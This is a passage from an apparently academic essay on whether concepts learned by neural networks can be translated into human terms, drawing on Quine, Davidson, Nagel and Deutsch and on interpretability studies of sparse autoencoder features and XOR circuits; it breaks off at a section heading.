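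Fazi's premise about common experience also seems too strong. People who have been blind from birth talk with sighted people about colours, and they know that ripe tomatoes are red and that red is closer to orange than to blue. Something is no doubt missing from their understanding, but they have learned a good part of the structure of the colour words, which is what Kuhn thinks speakers must share. If communication needs only such structure, a difference in bodies and lives doesn't settle in advance whether machine concepts are incommensurable with ours, and one has to look at particular concepts in particular models. Fazi's examples are image classifiers and the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. Language models are a harder test for her view because, even if they lack human experience, they have been trained on an enormous record of how people describe it.

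## Quine's indeterminacy of translation and the labelling of machine concepts

Kuhn and W. V. Quine both thought that translation can fail in principle. Kuhn held that some sentences have no exact translation in another vocabulary. Quine's thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, is that rival translations can fit all the evidence equally well, with no fact about which is correct. A researcher labelling the features of a trained model may face Kuhn's problem and find no human label for a feature, or face Quine's and find several, with nothing about the model that makes one of them correct.

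### Gavagai

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist translating a language that no outsider has ever learned, without an interpreter or a dictionary of a related language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, she says "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. Quine defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to agree with it, together with those that would prompt disagreement. If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have nearly the same stimulus meaning, she has translated the one-word sentence about as well as anyone could.

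Even this takes some judgement. Quine supposes that a local fly, easy to recognise by its long wings, stays near rabbits. People who see the fly above a movement in the grass answer yes to "Gavagai?", while the linguist, who has never heard of the fly, sees only moving grass. The fly may be part of what the word means, or the speakers may just know something about rabbits that she doesn't. Quine thinks no experiment could separate the meaning of a word from what a whole community knows about the thing.

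Quine's main argument is about individual words rather than whole sentences. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The word "gavagai" could apply to any of these, and people would agree to "Gavagai?" on the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help, because a finger that points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage. The linguist might point to the ears and then to the tail and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But first she has to translate the local expression for "is the same as", which might mean "is part of the same animal as". In that case, someone talking about rabbit parts would answer yes, as would someone talking about rabbits. She can always make an odd translation of one word fit by adjusting how she translates another.

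Quine called this the inscrutability of reference. He thought the physical facts settle whatever there is to settle, and that for language the relevant facts are how people are disposed to speak and respond. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that, on this view, the linguist is not missing anything if those facts fail to determine what "gavagai" refers to.

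### Proxies and rival manuals

A more general version, which Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls Quine's favourite, needs no rabbits. A proxy function *f* pairs each thing with a different thing, its proxy, so that no two things share one. For example, the proxy of a physical object could be the whole universe apart from that object. Now reinterpret the entire language. Each name stands for the proxy of what it used to stand for, and each predicate *F* becomes *F*\*, which applies to the proxies of the things *F* applied to. Then

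*a* is *F* if and only if *f*(*a*) is *F*\*.

On this reading, "Fido" refers to the whole universe except Fido, and "is a dog" is true of anything that consists of the whole universe except one dog. Every sentence keeps its truth value, and nobody has a reason to say anything different.

This argument leaves it fairly clear what whole sentences report. Quine's wider thesis is that two complete translation manuals could give the same foreign sentence English translations that nobody would call equivalent, and compensate in how they translate other sentences. He describes this as the serious and controversial thesis in a passage of *Pursuit of Truth* quoted by the reference site EncycloSearch. His argument for it supposes that two conflicting physical theories could agree about every possible observation. The linguist can match the speakers' observation reports with her own, but those reports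 fit both theories, so she could translate the speakers' talk about unobservable things as either one. She has little freedom in translating "Red" but much more in translating remarks about neutrinos, because people's responses to what is in front of them hardly constrain those translations.

### Labelling a feature

A researcher who labels a feature is in much the same position as Quine's linguist. Texts take the place of rabbits, and the feature's firing or not firing takes the place of yes and no. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the usual automated method. A language model reads texts on which the feature fires, writes a label, and then uses the label to predict where the feature will fire in other texts. The label scores well if the predictions are correct. In Quine's terms, this method only compares the label's stimulus meaning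 with the feature's.

Rotating the numbers inside a network can look like applying a proxy function. Suppose the activity at some point is (3, 1), and a later step combines it with the weights (1, 2) to give 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Now rotate both pairs by 90 degrees, which turns any pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The activity becomes (−1, 3), the weights become (−2, 1), and the result is still (−1) × (−2) + 3 × 1 = 5. The same works for any other activity, so a network built with the rotated numbers would behave exactly like the original.

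This leaves only the coordinates undetermined. The rotation changes the vehicle of a representation, but the same inputs still produce the same results. If favourable reviews gave high scores before, they still do, and "positive sentiment" is as good a label as it was. Unlike the rotation, Quine's proxies change what the words are about.

Even rotation doesn't always preserve the output, because many networks set each neuron's negative values to zero. If this happens before the readout, the original activity is unchanged and still gives 5, but the rotated activity (−1, 3) becomes (0, 3) and gives 3.

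Quine's rabbit parts have a closer counterpart in language models, whose only contact with the world may be text. Whenever a text is about coffee, its author was writing about coffee. A feature that fires on all such texts could therefore represent the drink or people's talk about it, and no input would contain one without the other. Williams and colleagues similarly ask whether language models represent things in the world or only the properties and distribution of words. For most purposes, the choice between these labels makes no difference because both predict the same firings.

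Labels cause more trouble when they make the same predictions for every text tested but different predictions for new ones. Suppose a feature has fired on "a cup of coffee" and "she drank some wine" and on nothing else in the test set. The labels "drinks such as coffee and wine" and "whatever follows *cup of* or *drank*" both fit these results perfectly. They make different predictions for "a cup of poison", which wasn't in the set.

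### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues found a similar case among published sparse autoencoder features from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. Another model had labelled one feature "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". The feature fired on words after "cup of" and "drank", including "poison", but not on "coffee" by itself. The label presumably looked good because the words after those phrases usually name drinks.

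The feature in the paper's title had the label "references to coffee" and came from near the end of the network. It fired on "coffee" and related terms, but also on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a sentence in which five people at a funeral lower something. The model normally continued with a coffin, but when they pushed the feature far below its usual level, it wrote about a casket. The word changed but the text still described a burial, as one would expect if the feature is about the letters "coff". Ronge and colleagues draw this conclusion and report the same pattern for a "Morocco" feature that also fires on "morsel" and "morals".

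They chose their examples by hand from one model and don't claim that the examples are representative. "Coff" would also be an incomplete description of the coffee feature if the related terms the feature fires on include some without those letters, such as "espresso".

A single layer of the model also had five features labelled as distinct concepts related to coffee. To test whether the features differed as labelled, Ronge and colleagues chose ten phrases to suit each one, such as "WiFi" for the feature about cafés. Only two of the five sets of phrases got their strongest response from the intended feature.

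### Chomsky's reply

None of this yet supports Quine. There was always a fact about how the coffee feature responds to "coffin", and researchers discovered it by trying the word. Noam Chomsky made a more general argument against Quine in the late 1960s. All interesting theories, including those in physics, go beyond their evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about electrons. Chomsky thought that a linguist's claims about meaning were also about something real, in the speaker's mind, and were uncertain only in the way that all science is.

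Quine replied that translation has an additional problem. If we settled on a complete physical theory and knew every physical fact about a speaker, our questions about electrons would have answers, but both translation manuals would still fit those facts.

Nobody will ever know that much about a speaker. A trained model comes much closer, because researchers can read every weight and run it on as many inputs as they like. Suppose that someone does this for the coffee feature until she knows every input that activates it and every effect it has. Two accounts remain possible:

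- The feature represents the letters "coff", and it is right to fire on "coffin".
- The feature represents coffee, and it makes a mistake when it fires on "coffin".

More inputs can't help a researcher choose between the accounts, because they predict the same firings and differ only in which ones they count as errors. Like Quine's linguist, who can adjust one translation to make up for a change in another, she can change a feature's label and then change which firings she counts as mistakes. The tests that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from Harding don't settle the choice either. They require that a feature can misrepresent, but a researcher has to know what the feature represents before she can say when it misrepresents.

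Chomsky could answer that one account is better. The coffee account has to treat "coffin" as an unexplained slip, and then explain why suppressing the feature removes that word but not the subject of burial. The letters account explains both. This seems a good reason to prefer it, and scientists use such reasons all the time. It is less clear that one label in every pair will be so obviously better, and Quine would say that the more convenient account need not be the true one.

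### What interventions add

Other critics have thought that Quine gave his linguist too little evidence. Dolan (1967) argued that Quine's criteria leave out much of the evidence that bears on a translation manual, so indeterminacy doesn't follow from them. The objection looks even stronger for models, because interpretability researchers routinely do something like deleting one thought, replacing it with another, and asking the same question again a thousand times, which no field linguist could do with a speaker. An intervention made the letters account of the coffee feature convincing.

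In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether interventions leave only one explanation. They used networks so small that they could check a very large number of the explanations they allowed, and in some cases all of them. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "*A* or *B*, but not both" and "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*".

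They first listed every circuit, meaning a part of the network that still computed XOR perfectly on its own, and found 85. They then looked for consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for computing XOR and searching the network for places where each might be happening. They tested each candidate by intervention, changing an intermediate step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking that the outputs still agreed. 159 different matches passed perfectly, with some for each algorithm.

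Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that these networks are far from a large language model.

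The results show that passing intervention tests doesn't make an explanation unique, but not that a feature has hundreds of thousands of equally good labels. Some of the 85 circuits, though they work alone, may be irrelevant to what the intact network does. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component.

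Some of the rival readings may also arise because we allow only logic gates as labels. Suppose that a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we call anything above 0.3 "on", the neuron is an OR gate. If we call anything above 0.7 "on", it is an AND gate. Both readings can pass if we choose suitable readings for the later neurons. But the neuron is counting how many inputs are 1, and someone who could describe it that way would not need to choose between the gates. A researcher with several labels that all roughly fit may likewise be missing the right concept, in which case she has mistaken Kuhn's incommensurability for Quine's indeterminacy.

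### Dictionaries that change with the seed

The features that a sparse autoencoder learns, and that people then label, depend partly on chance. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had about 33,000 features and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, with only the seed differing.

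Because the features come out in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose paired each one with its best counterpart in the other dictionary. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. An autoencoder has one set of directions for detecting features and another for rebuilding the activity from them. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both sets, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the others.

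Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its behaviour well. Its nearest match in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A researcher who used only the other seed might not have found the Supreme Court feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. However, the proportion of shared features depends on the method. An older type of autoencoder was more stable in their tests, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries had found over 90% of features shared.

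*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a later study, makes the disagreement look less serious. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, varying only the random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs. (Their dictionaries were smaller and their matching rule was looser, so this isn't directly comparable with the 42%.) Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing the unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments.

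The unstable features of different runs lay in roughly the same region of activation space, although their individual directions differed. Similarly, one surveyor might describe a field in terms of north and east, and another in terms of north-east and south-east. Their labels would differ, but each could work out the other's measurements. This is the rotation example again, except that the axes now have labels, which change when the axes are turned. Where two dictionaries from different seeds differ for this reason, they conflict no more than Kuhn's maps of the United States with different grids.

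More training data can make the dictionaries more alike, but it may not make them the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on up to 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Even the smallest runs, however, rebuilt the model's activity nearly as well as the largest. The paper also proves that two runs will end up with the same features under certain conditions. One condition is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features, and more data can't make this true if it isn't.

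So a good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own categories. But researchers can train several dictionaries and give more weight to the features that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from such features with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

### Lewis and natural meanings

In the 1980s, David Lewis answered arguments like Quine's by proposing that some meanings are better candidates than others, regardless of how people use a word. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, while other properties group things arbitrarily. If two meanings fit our use of a word equally well, the word has the more natural one. "Green" therefore means green rather than grue, and "Fido" refers to a dog rather than to the rest of the universe.

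Lewis's view deals well with the strangest rivals. It implies that a researcher who labelled a feature "coffee until 2040 and tea afterwards" would be wrong, not just eccentric. It helps much less with the two accounts of the coffee feature. For Lewis, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and a property is less natural the longer its definition in those terms. Nobody can write such a definition for coffee or for the letters "coff", let alone say which would be shorter.

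In practice, people would probably judge naturalness by what seems simple to them. For machine concepts this begs the question, because a category that cuts across ours will always seem unnatural to us. People would choose "disease" over the factor behind falling lifespans in Cappelen and Dever's story, however well the system's category worked. Lewis can answer that naturalness has to be weighed against fit. If "disease" doesn't fit the case of the migratory birds, it may be the worse label even though it is more natural. But then naturalness decides only between labels that fit the evidence about equally well.

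A simpler substitute is to prefer the smallest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity picked out a single explanation for their networks. They also ask whether it is reasonable to reject a completely different explanation only because it uses one more neuron.

### What full access to the weights leaves open

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are more confident than Quine, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, and that how faithfully an explanation fits a model is well defined. Both claims may be true, but a well-defined standard can still give several explanations the same score, as the standards now in use do for the XOR networks.

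Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, use Quine's "gavagai" example to argue that a chatbot's fluent English doesn't show that it means what we mean by its words. They want to base mutual understanding on a shared conceptual structure, and they say that people should align AI systems with human concepts before trying to align them with human values. Their warning about fluency is a good one, but Quine's argument also applies to shared structure. A proxy function preserves every relation among the sentences of a language while changing what all the words refer to. Identical structure alone would therefore not show that two systems' words refer to the same things.

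Rane and colleagues discuss an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" on the basis of snow in the background. They describe it as having learned that "wolf" means the snow. One could equally say that it treats snow as evidence of wolves, like the people who treat the fly as evidence of rabbits. Testing it on wolves in summer meadows and on empty snowfields would show what it responds to, but would not settle whether to call its responses to empty snowfields correct uses of a strange concept or mistakes about wolves.

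The answer may lie in the model's training history rather than in its weights. Quine studied a speaker's present dispositions and deliberately set aside how the speaker had acquired them. Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about what makes something a representation of cats rather than of dogs or cat-shaped things. On one family of theories, this depends on the representation's history, so we should ask why training kept the coffee feature. If firing on "coffin" helped the model predict text, then "coff" is the better label. If only the coffee cases helped, and firing on "coffin" was an accidental by-product, there is a good case for calling that firing an error. To find out, researchers would need the training data and earlier versions of the model, which developers often don't release.

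If the history doesn't decide which label to use either, the label's purpose still can. Someone using the feature to filter out coffee advertisements should count "coffin" as a mistake, because an undertaker's advertisement would also activate the feature. Someone trying to predict which words the model will avoid when the feature is suppressed should use the label "coff".

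## Arguments that no concept is beyond human expression

Kuhn thought that people can learn any human vocabulary, even one they cannot translate, but he gave no argument that covers machines. Two other arguments would, if sound, limit how far a machine concept can be from human understanding. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that nobody can make sense of a conceptual scheme (a system of concepts for sorting the world) that differs completely from ours. The physicist David Deutsch argues that human understanding is universal, in roughly the sense that an ordinary computer can run any program.

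### Davidson's argument

Davidson begins with the oddity that people who believe in radically different conceptual schemes describe those schemes in familiar terms. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi contains a picture of the world too foreign to match up with English, yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. Kuhn uses the vocabulary of the science after a revolution to describe the science before it. Davidson argues that if English can describe the differences, they can't be all that deep.

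His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Schemes go with languages. Two people have different schemes only if nobody can translate the language of one into the language of the other.
2. A scheme completely different from ours would be a language whose sentences are largely true but which we cannot translate.
3. We don't understand what it is for the sentences of a language to be true apart from translating them into a language we know.
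4. So the idea of a completely different scheme makes no sense.
5. Where translation fails only in part, nothing forces us to say that the speakers have different concepts rather than different beliefs.
6. So we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from ours.

Davidson reaches the second step by looking at what philosophers think schemes do. Some think that a scheme organises the world. Davidson replies that organising something means arranging the things in it, as organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts. A language that organised the world would therefore have to pick out things in it, and would then have a good deal in common with ours. Others think that a scheme fits experience. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so a foreign scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

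For the third step he relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who proposed a test, Convention T, for any theory of what makes the sentences of a language true. For every sentence *s* of the language, the theory must imply a statement of the form

*s* is true if and only if *p*,

where *p* is a translation of *s* into the language of the theory. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Nobody can complete such a statement for a sentence they can't translate. Davidson thinks that Convention T captures our best intuition about truth, so he sees little hope of separating truth from translation.

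Davidson considers whether a chain of languages could get round this argument. Suppose that we can translate Saturnian into English and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but the small differences add up and nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnians correctly. The same doubt arises when a researcher asks one language model to explain the features of another.

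The fifth step concerns languages that we can partly translate. We work out what people mean from the sentences they accept as true, but what they accept also depends on their beliefs. Suppose you and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and your friend admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in how far back the smaller mast stands. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for the boats you call ketches.

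An interpreter of an unknown language must start by assuming that its speakers are right about most things, an assumption called the principle of charity. Davidson insists that it is necessary, because there are no mistakes for the interpreter to find until she has used it to match up the two languages. If a speaker then rejects a sentence that she accepts, she can attribute this to a different belief or a different concept, and no general principle determines which.

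### Languages and truth

The first step of Davidson's argument fits machine concepts badly. A feature in the middle of a network isn't a word, and the network doesn't make statements with it. Davidson held that a person can't lose language and keep the power of thought, but a system might represent a distinction and act on it without having a sentence for it. His defenders could refuse to call such a representation a concept, but then his conclusion doesn't cover most of what researchers find inside models.

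Producing English sentences doesn't settle what concepts a language model has. Cappelen and Dever point out that a system that prints "Lucie is high risk" need not mean that Lucie is high risk. Davidson makes a similar point about people. If a government made everyone replace their words for feelings with words for states of the body, people might use the new words just as they had used the old ones, so a change of vocabulary doesn't prove a change of concepts.

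Fitting the evidence is also probably not the same as being true. Quine's two conflicting physical theories would both fit all the evidence, but they couldn't both be true. Someone who believes in different schemes could therefore say that a foreign scheme fits the evidence in this weaker sense, without relying on the notion of truth. The weaker sense seems the natural one for trained models, because we can measure how well a model predicts without translating anything inside it.

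Davidson's appeal to Tarski may prove less than he wants. Convention T sets a standard for theories of truth that we state in our own language, so we can't spell out, sentence by sentence, what would make Plutonian sentences true. But it doesn't obviously follow that none of them are true, or that we don't understand someone who suggests that some are.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel defended the idea of truths beyond our understanding in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Sedivy (2009), in *Nagel*, quotes his claim that we have a perfectly good concept of "all the things humans are constitutionally incapable of ever conceiving". Nagel imagines a series of conceptions of the world, each containing the more limited ones. Ours contains some smaller conceptions, and larger ones may contain ours. We could reach some of these larger conceptions through new discoveries, but others would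 always be too large for us.

His main example is people with a permanent mental age of nine. Other adults know truths that these people could never be taught to grasp. Someone with this limitation could still argue, as Davidson does, that because she understands truth only through sentences she can translate into her own, it makes no sense to suppose that there are truths she and people like her could never state. She would be wrong, and we could list some of those truths. There might be beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above hers, and it is hard to see why the same reasoning would be more reliable when we use it.

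Davidson says in parentheses that he will ignore cases where translation works in only one direction. Nagel's example is such a case, since we can translate everything the people in it say, but they can't translate everything we say.

Edward (2009) argues in *Nagel on Conceivability* that Nagel hasn't refuted Davidson. On his reading, Nagel only explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond us, and never discusses the appeal to Tarski. Edward compares this to attacking determinism by explaining why people believe in free will. The comparison seems a little harsh. If the same reasoning leads the nine-year-olds to a false conclusion, either the reasoning is flawed or they differ from us in some relevant way, and Davidson's defenders need to say which.

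Edward himself suggests an answer for them. A child who knows how to play chess is watching a game when one player resigns. The players explain that the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves and show how on the board, but the child can't follow. Further tests show that the child can follow only much simpler cases. The child has every concept in the explanation, including "king", "move" and "checkmate", and still can't understand it. So a person may be unable to grasp a truth that their own language can express. Davidson can therefore accept that some truths are beyond us, as long as our language can express them.

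This works for chess because the child isn't missing a concept. Nagel's argument also covers people who lack the concepts that a mathematical truth requires and could never acquire them. They might speak English, but English has words for these concepts only because other speakers understand them. If everyone had a permanent mental age of nine, those words wouldn't exist. Davidson's claim would then hold for these people only if a language could express truths whose key terms none of its speakers could ever understand, and it is hard to see what that would mean.

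### Charity and single concepts

In discussing partial failure, Davidson argues that because we lack a general principle, we could never judge someone's concepts to be radically different. But interpreters can often manage without one. In his example, your friend's good eyesight was a reason to think that he used the word differently. Researchers have more evidence when they study models, since they can test whether an odd grouping, such as most dogs with a few foxes, helps the model predict.

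Charity can also make an interpretation look better than it is. An interpreter who has to count speakers as right by her own standards will tend to find her own concepts in what they say. Davidson quotes Quine's admission that we can't help fitting a foreign pattern to our own when we translate it. Someone who labels a feature "references to coffee" and dismisses its response to "coffin" as noise is being charitable in the same way. If interpretation nearly always ends in a human label, that is weak evidence that the model has the human concept.

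Davidson also concedes more about single concepts than his conclusion suggests. He accepts that one language may have a predicate when no word or phrase in another language applies to exactly the same things. He thinks we can recognise such a gap when it is local, because the two languages pick out the same objects and we can translate most of the rest.

This is almost exactly the situation in Cappelen and Dever's story about falling lifespans. The people in it know what hospital patients, migratory birds and high pressure are, and why they built the system. They lack only a predicate for what the cases have in common. Davidson's argument therefore counts against Fazi's claim that human and machine abstraction have no common ground. It does not count against the more modest claim that a few machine concepts have no exact translation, a claim that fits Kuhn's later work.

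### Classifying without beliefs

Cappelen and Dever consider the objection that nothing is really untranslatable, because an interpreter could always produce some translation. One of their two reasons for doubting this is that an interpreter might see that some activity is intelligent, and even that it sorts things into categories, but find that none of her own categories divides things in the same way.

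Suppose a creature sorts twigs, stones and shells into two heaps. It always puts the same object in the same heap, others of its kind agree, and they build their nests only from the heap on the left. An observer could tell that the creature was classifying things but not predict where the next stone would go. Davidson could probably accept this, since the observer and the creature deal with the same objects. He would object only if everything the creature did was equally baffling, because it would then be hard to tell whether the creature was sorting anything.

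Cappelen and Dever put more weight on their other reason, which is that Davidson's kind of interpretation may not apply to AI systems. It works by finding beliefs and desires that make sense of what someone does, and an AI system may have no desires and only something loosely like beliefs. They suggest that such a system may be more a tool for expanding our knowledge than a possessor of its own, although people might still be able to interpret it in light of the human purposes it serves.

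This does not obviously refute Davidson. He could agree and add that a system without beliefs has no concepts to translate. His argument would then not apply to the system, which would leave untranslatable machine concepts possible but give no reason to believe they exist. Whether his argument applies also depends on the system. An AI agent that pursues a goal over many steps and changes its plan when it learns something is easier to describe in terms of beliefs and desires than GPT-3, the text predictor that Cappelen and Dever mention. But an interpreter who worked out everything the agent believed might still miss its unfamiliar concepts, because a feature deep in the network can affect what the agent does without appearing in any sentence the agent accepts as true.

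### Causal role and content

Davidson looked for a way to recognise a language without being able to translate it, and he didn't find one. Researchers might be able to recognise a machine concept they can't translate by what a feature does inside the model. The three tests that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from Harding require researchers to say what property a feature represents, but they can adapt the tests for a feature they can't label.

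In the lifespan system, for example, she could look for a pattern that the system produces for both the flock of birds and the spell of high pressure. She could delete it and see whether the forecasts get much worse than when she deletes a random pattern. Then she could copy the pattern into the system's activity for a healthy patient and see whether the system now forecasts an early death. If so, she would have shown, without translating anything, that the system treats these cases as alike in some way that affects its forecasts.

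Something can have a causal role without representing anything. Suppose one number in a network keeps the activity of a layer from growing too large. Deleting it would ruin the model's output, and changing it would have predictable effects, but the number isn't about anything. The parts of any machine have causal roles, including a car's radiator, which doesn't represent anything. The requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent is hard to apply to an unlabelled feature, because nobody knows what the feature is supposed to respond to.

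The system's task gives the researcher some evidence that the copied pattern has content. If the healthy patient lives to ninety, the forecast of an early death was false, and everyone can see this because people understand lifespans. The researcher can say that the pattern misled the system, and she has some reason to think that it stands for something connected with lifespans. She still doesn't know what that is, because several properties might account equally well for the system's successes and failures.

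This evidence depends on understanding what the rest of the system is for. Cappelen and Dever's map-making system has changed its methods so much that nobody can tell a good map from a bad one. With that system, the researcher would have no false forecast to point to, only causes and effects. A feature's causal role therefore bypasses Davidson's test when people understand most of what surrounds the feature, and he had already allowed for such local gaps in understanding.

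### Universal explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present Deutsch's argument, from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), as an analogy with computing. Unlike Davidson's argument, it does not depend on translation. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so an old machine can in principle run any program that a new one can. Some minds may be universal in a similar way, able to understand any other mind in the same class. If human minds and AI systems both belong to that class, humans can understand how AI systems work.

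Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into two versions of their principle of explanatory optimism. Both are about intelligences that contain implicit explanations of the world and fall within "some explanatory complexity class". Under the strong version, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence, and under the weak version they can understand most of it.

They offer both principles as conjectures and don't argue that either is true. They leave others to define an explanatory complexity class, decide how to measure "most", and find a proof. They do argue that interpretability research needs at least the weak principle, and that researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes it, but this shows only that the principle is important, not that it is true.

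Human history gives the principle some support. People with much the same brains as Stone Age hunters have come to understand quantum mechanics, with the help of notation, instruments and one another. It is hard to name a subject in which progress stopped because the human brain could go no further. But people might not notice the concepts they can't form, and Nagel's nine-year-olds could make the same argument from everything they had learned.

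The undefined class is a more serious problem. If it contains only intelligences that humans can understand, the principles are true by definition. Under any other definition, we need a reason to think that humans can understand everything in the class and that large neural networks belong to it.

The analogy with computers also has a gap, because simulating something isn't the same as understanding it. A person with a pencil and enough paper could do all the arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, the small language model with the coffee feature. The model has about eight billion weights, and processing one token takes roughly one multiplication per weight. At one multiplication per second, this would take about 250 years without a break. The person would then know which token the model predicts next, but not why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would presumably agree, since they think an explanation must compress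 what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. They note that a zip file compresses data without making it any clearer.

### Time and tools

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that people have limited memory, attention and speed. The strong principle is that people could understand AI systems if they had enough time, memory devices, other aids to thinking, and "good, concise explanations". The last condition makes the principle much easier to accept, because it isn't surprising that people can understand a machine concept once someone has a short, clear explanation of it. The principle still needs proof that every important machine concept has such an explanation. A concept whose shortest definition in human terms would fill a thousand books has no concise explanation.

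In AskPhilosophers' *Do you think that there are things humans cannot understand*, a reader objects to Nagel's reported remark that nine-year-olds can't understand Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. The reader argues that nine-year-olds are very smart and may lack only the time and the information.

Edward's chess example shows what a child could do with more time. Suppose the losing player has thirty possible replies to each of the first three moves. There are then 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 sequences of replies, and a child who checked one a minute would finish in 450 hours. By keeping track in a notebook, the child could be certain that checkmate was unavoidable and would have understood every step. But the child still wouldn't see what a strong player sees immediately, perhaps that the king's own pawns have trapped it, and would have to repeat the whole process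 in the next game.

Whether the child's achievement counts as understanding depends on what the understanding is for. Someone who only wants to know whether a machine's conclusion is right may be content to check the steps, however many there are. But recognising the concept in new cases, or combining it with other ideas, requires a form short enough to keep in mind. Speed can also matter, because a person who takes ten years to check whether a concept applies can't use it to supervise a system that acts within seconds.

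The kind of tool also matters. The child's notebook only stores what the child has worked out. A detector that lights up whenever a machine concept applies does the classifying itself, so a person who uses it is deferring to it. If such detectors count as tools, the strong principle becomes trivial, because the AI system is itself one.

The weak principle requires less, but it may leave out what people most want to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" could be measured by variance explained, the share of the variation in a model's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. In the lifespan system, age, smoking and income might account for 95% of the variation in the forecasts. If the unknown factor accounted for the other 5%, the weak principle could still be true of the system, even though people built it to find that factor.

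### Which grades the arguments would rule out

If Davidson is right that the idea of total translation failure makes no sense, no system can have nearly all of its concepts in grades (d) and (e), where people can use a concept only by deferring to the machine (d) or can only designate it (e). A single concept could still be in any of the five grades, because Davidson accepts that some predicates in one language have no match in another.

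Nagel takes Davidson to be making the stronger claim that our language can state every truth that any other language can. If so, (d) and (e) would be empty. So would (c), the concepts that people can learn from examples but not define, unless "our language" includes new words learned this way. However, the claim is hard to reconcile with what Davidson concedes about single predicates, and it applies to features only if they belong to something like a language.

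Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strong principle would also mean that (d) and (e) contain no concepts that are important for a model's behaviour, since people who understand a concept don't have to rely on the machine to apply it. The weak principle would allow concepts in every grade and only limit how much of the important behaviour depends on those in (d) and (e).

None of these arguments rules out grade (b). If a machine concept had a definition too long for anyone to work with, Davidson's argument would still hold because English could express the concept, and the strong principle could still be true because people would understand it eventually.

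## Whether trained models contain concepts without human counterparts

Davidson's and Deutsch's arguments do not settle what is inside a trained model. Pierucci and colleagues argue that there are concepts beyond human reach, partly by proving that there are more ways of sorting a network's internal states than there are finite descriptions. The proof is correct, but it provides very little information about the concepts that networks use.

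### The cardinality argument

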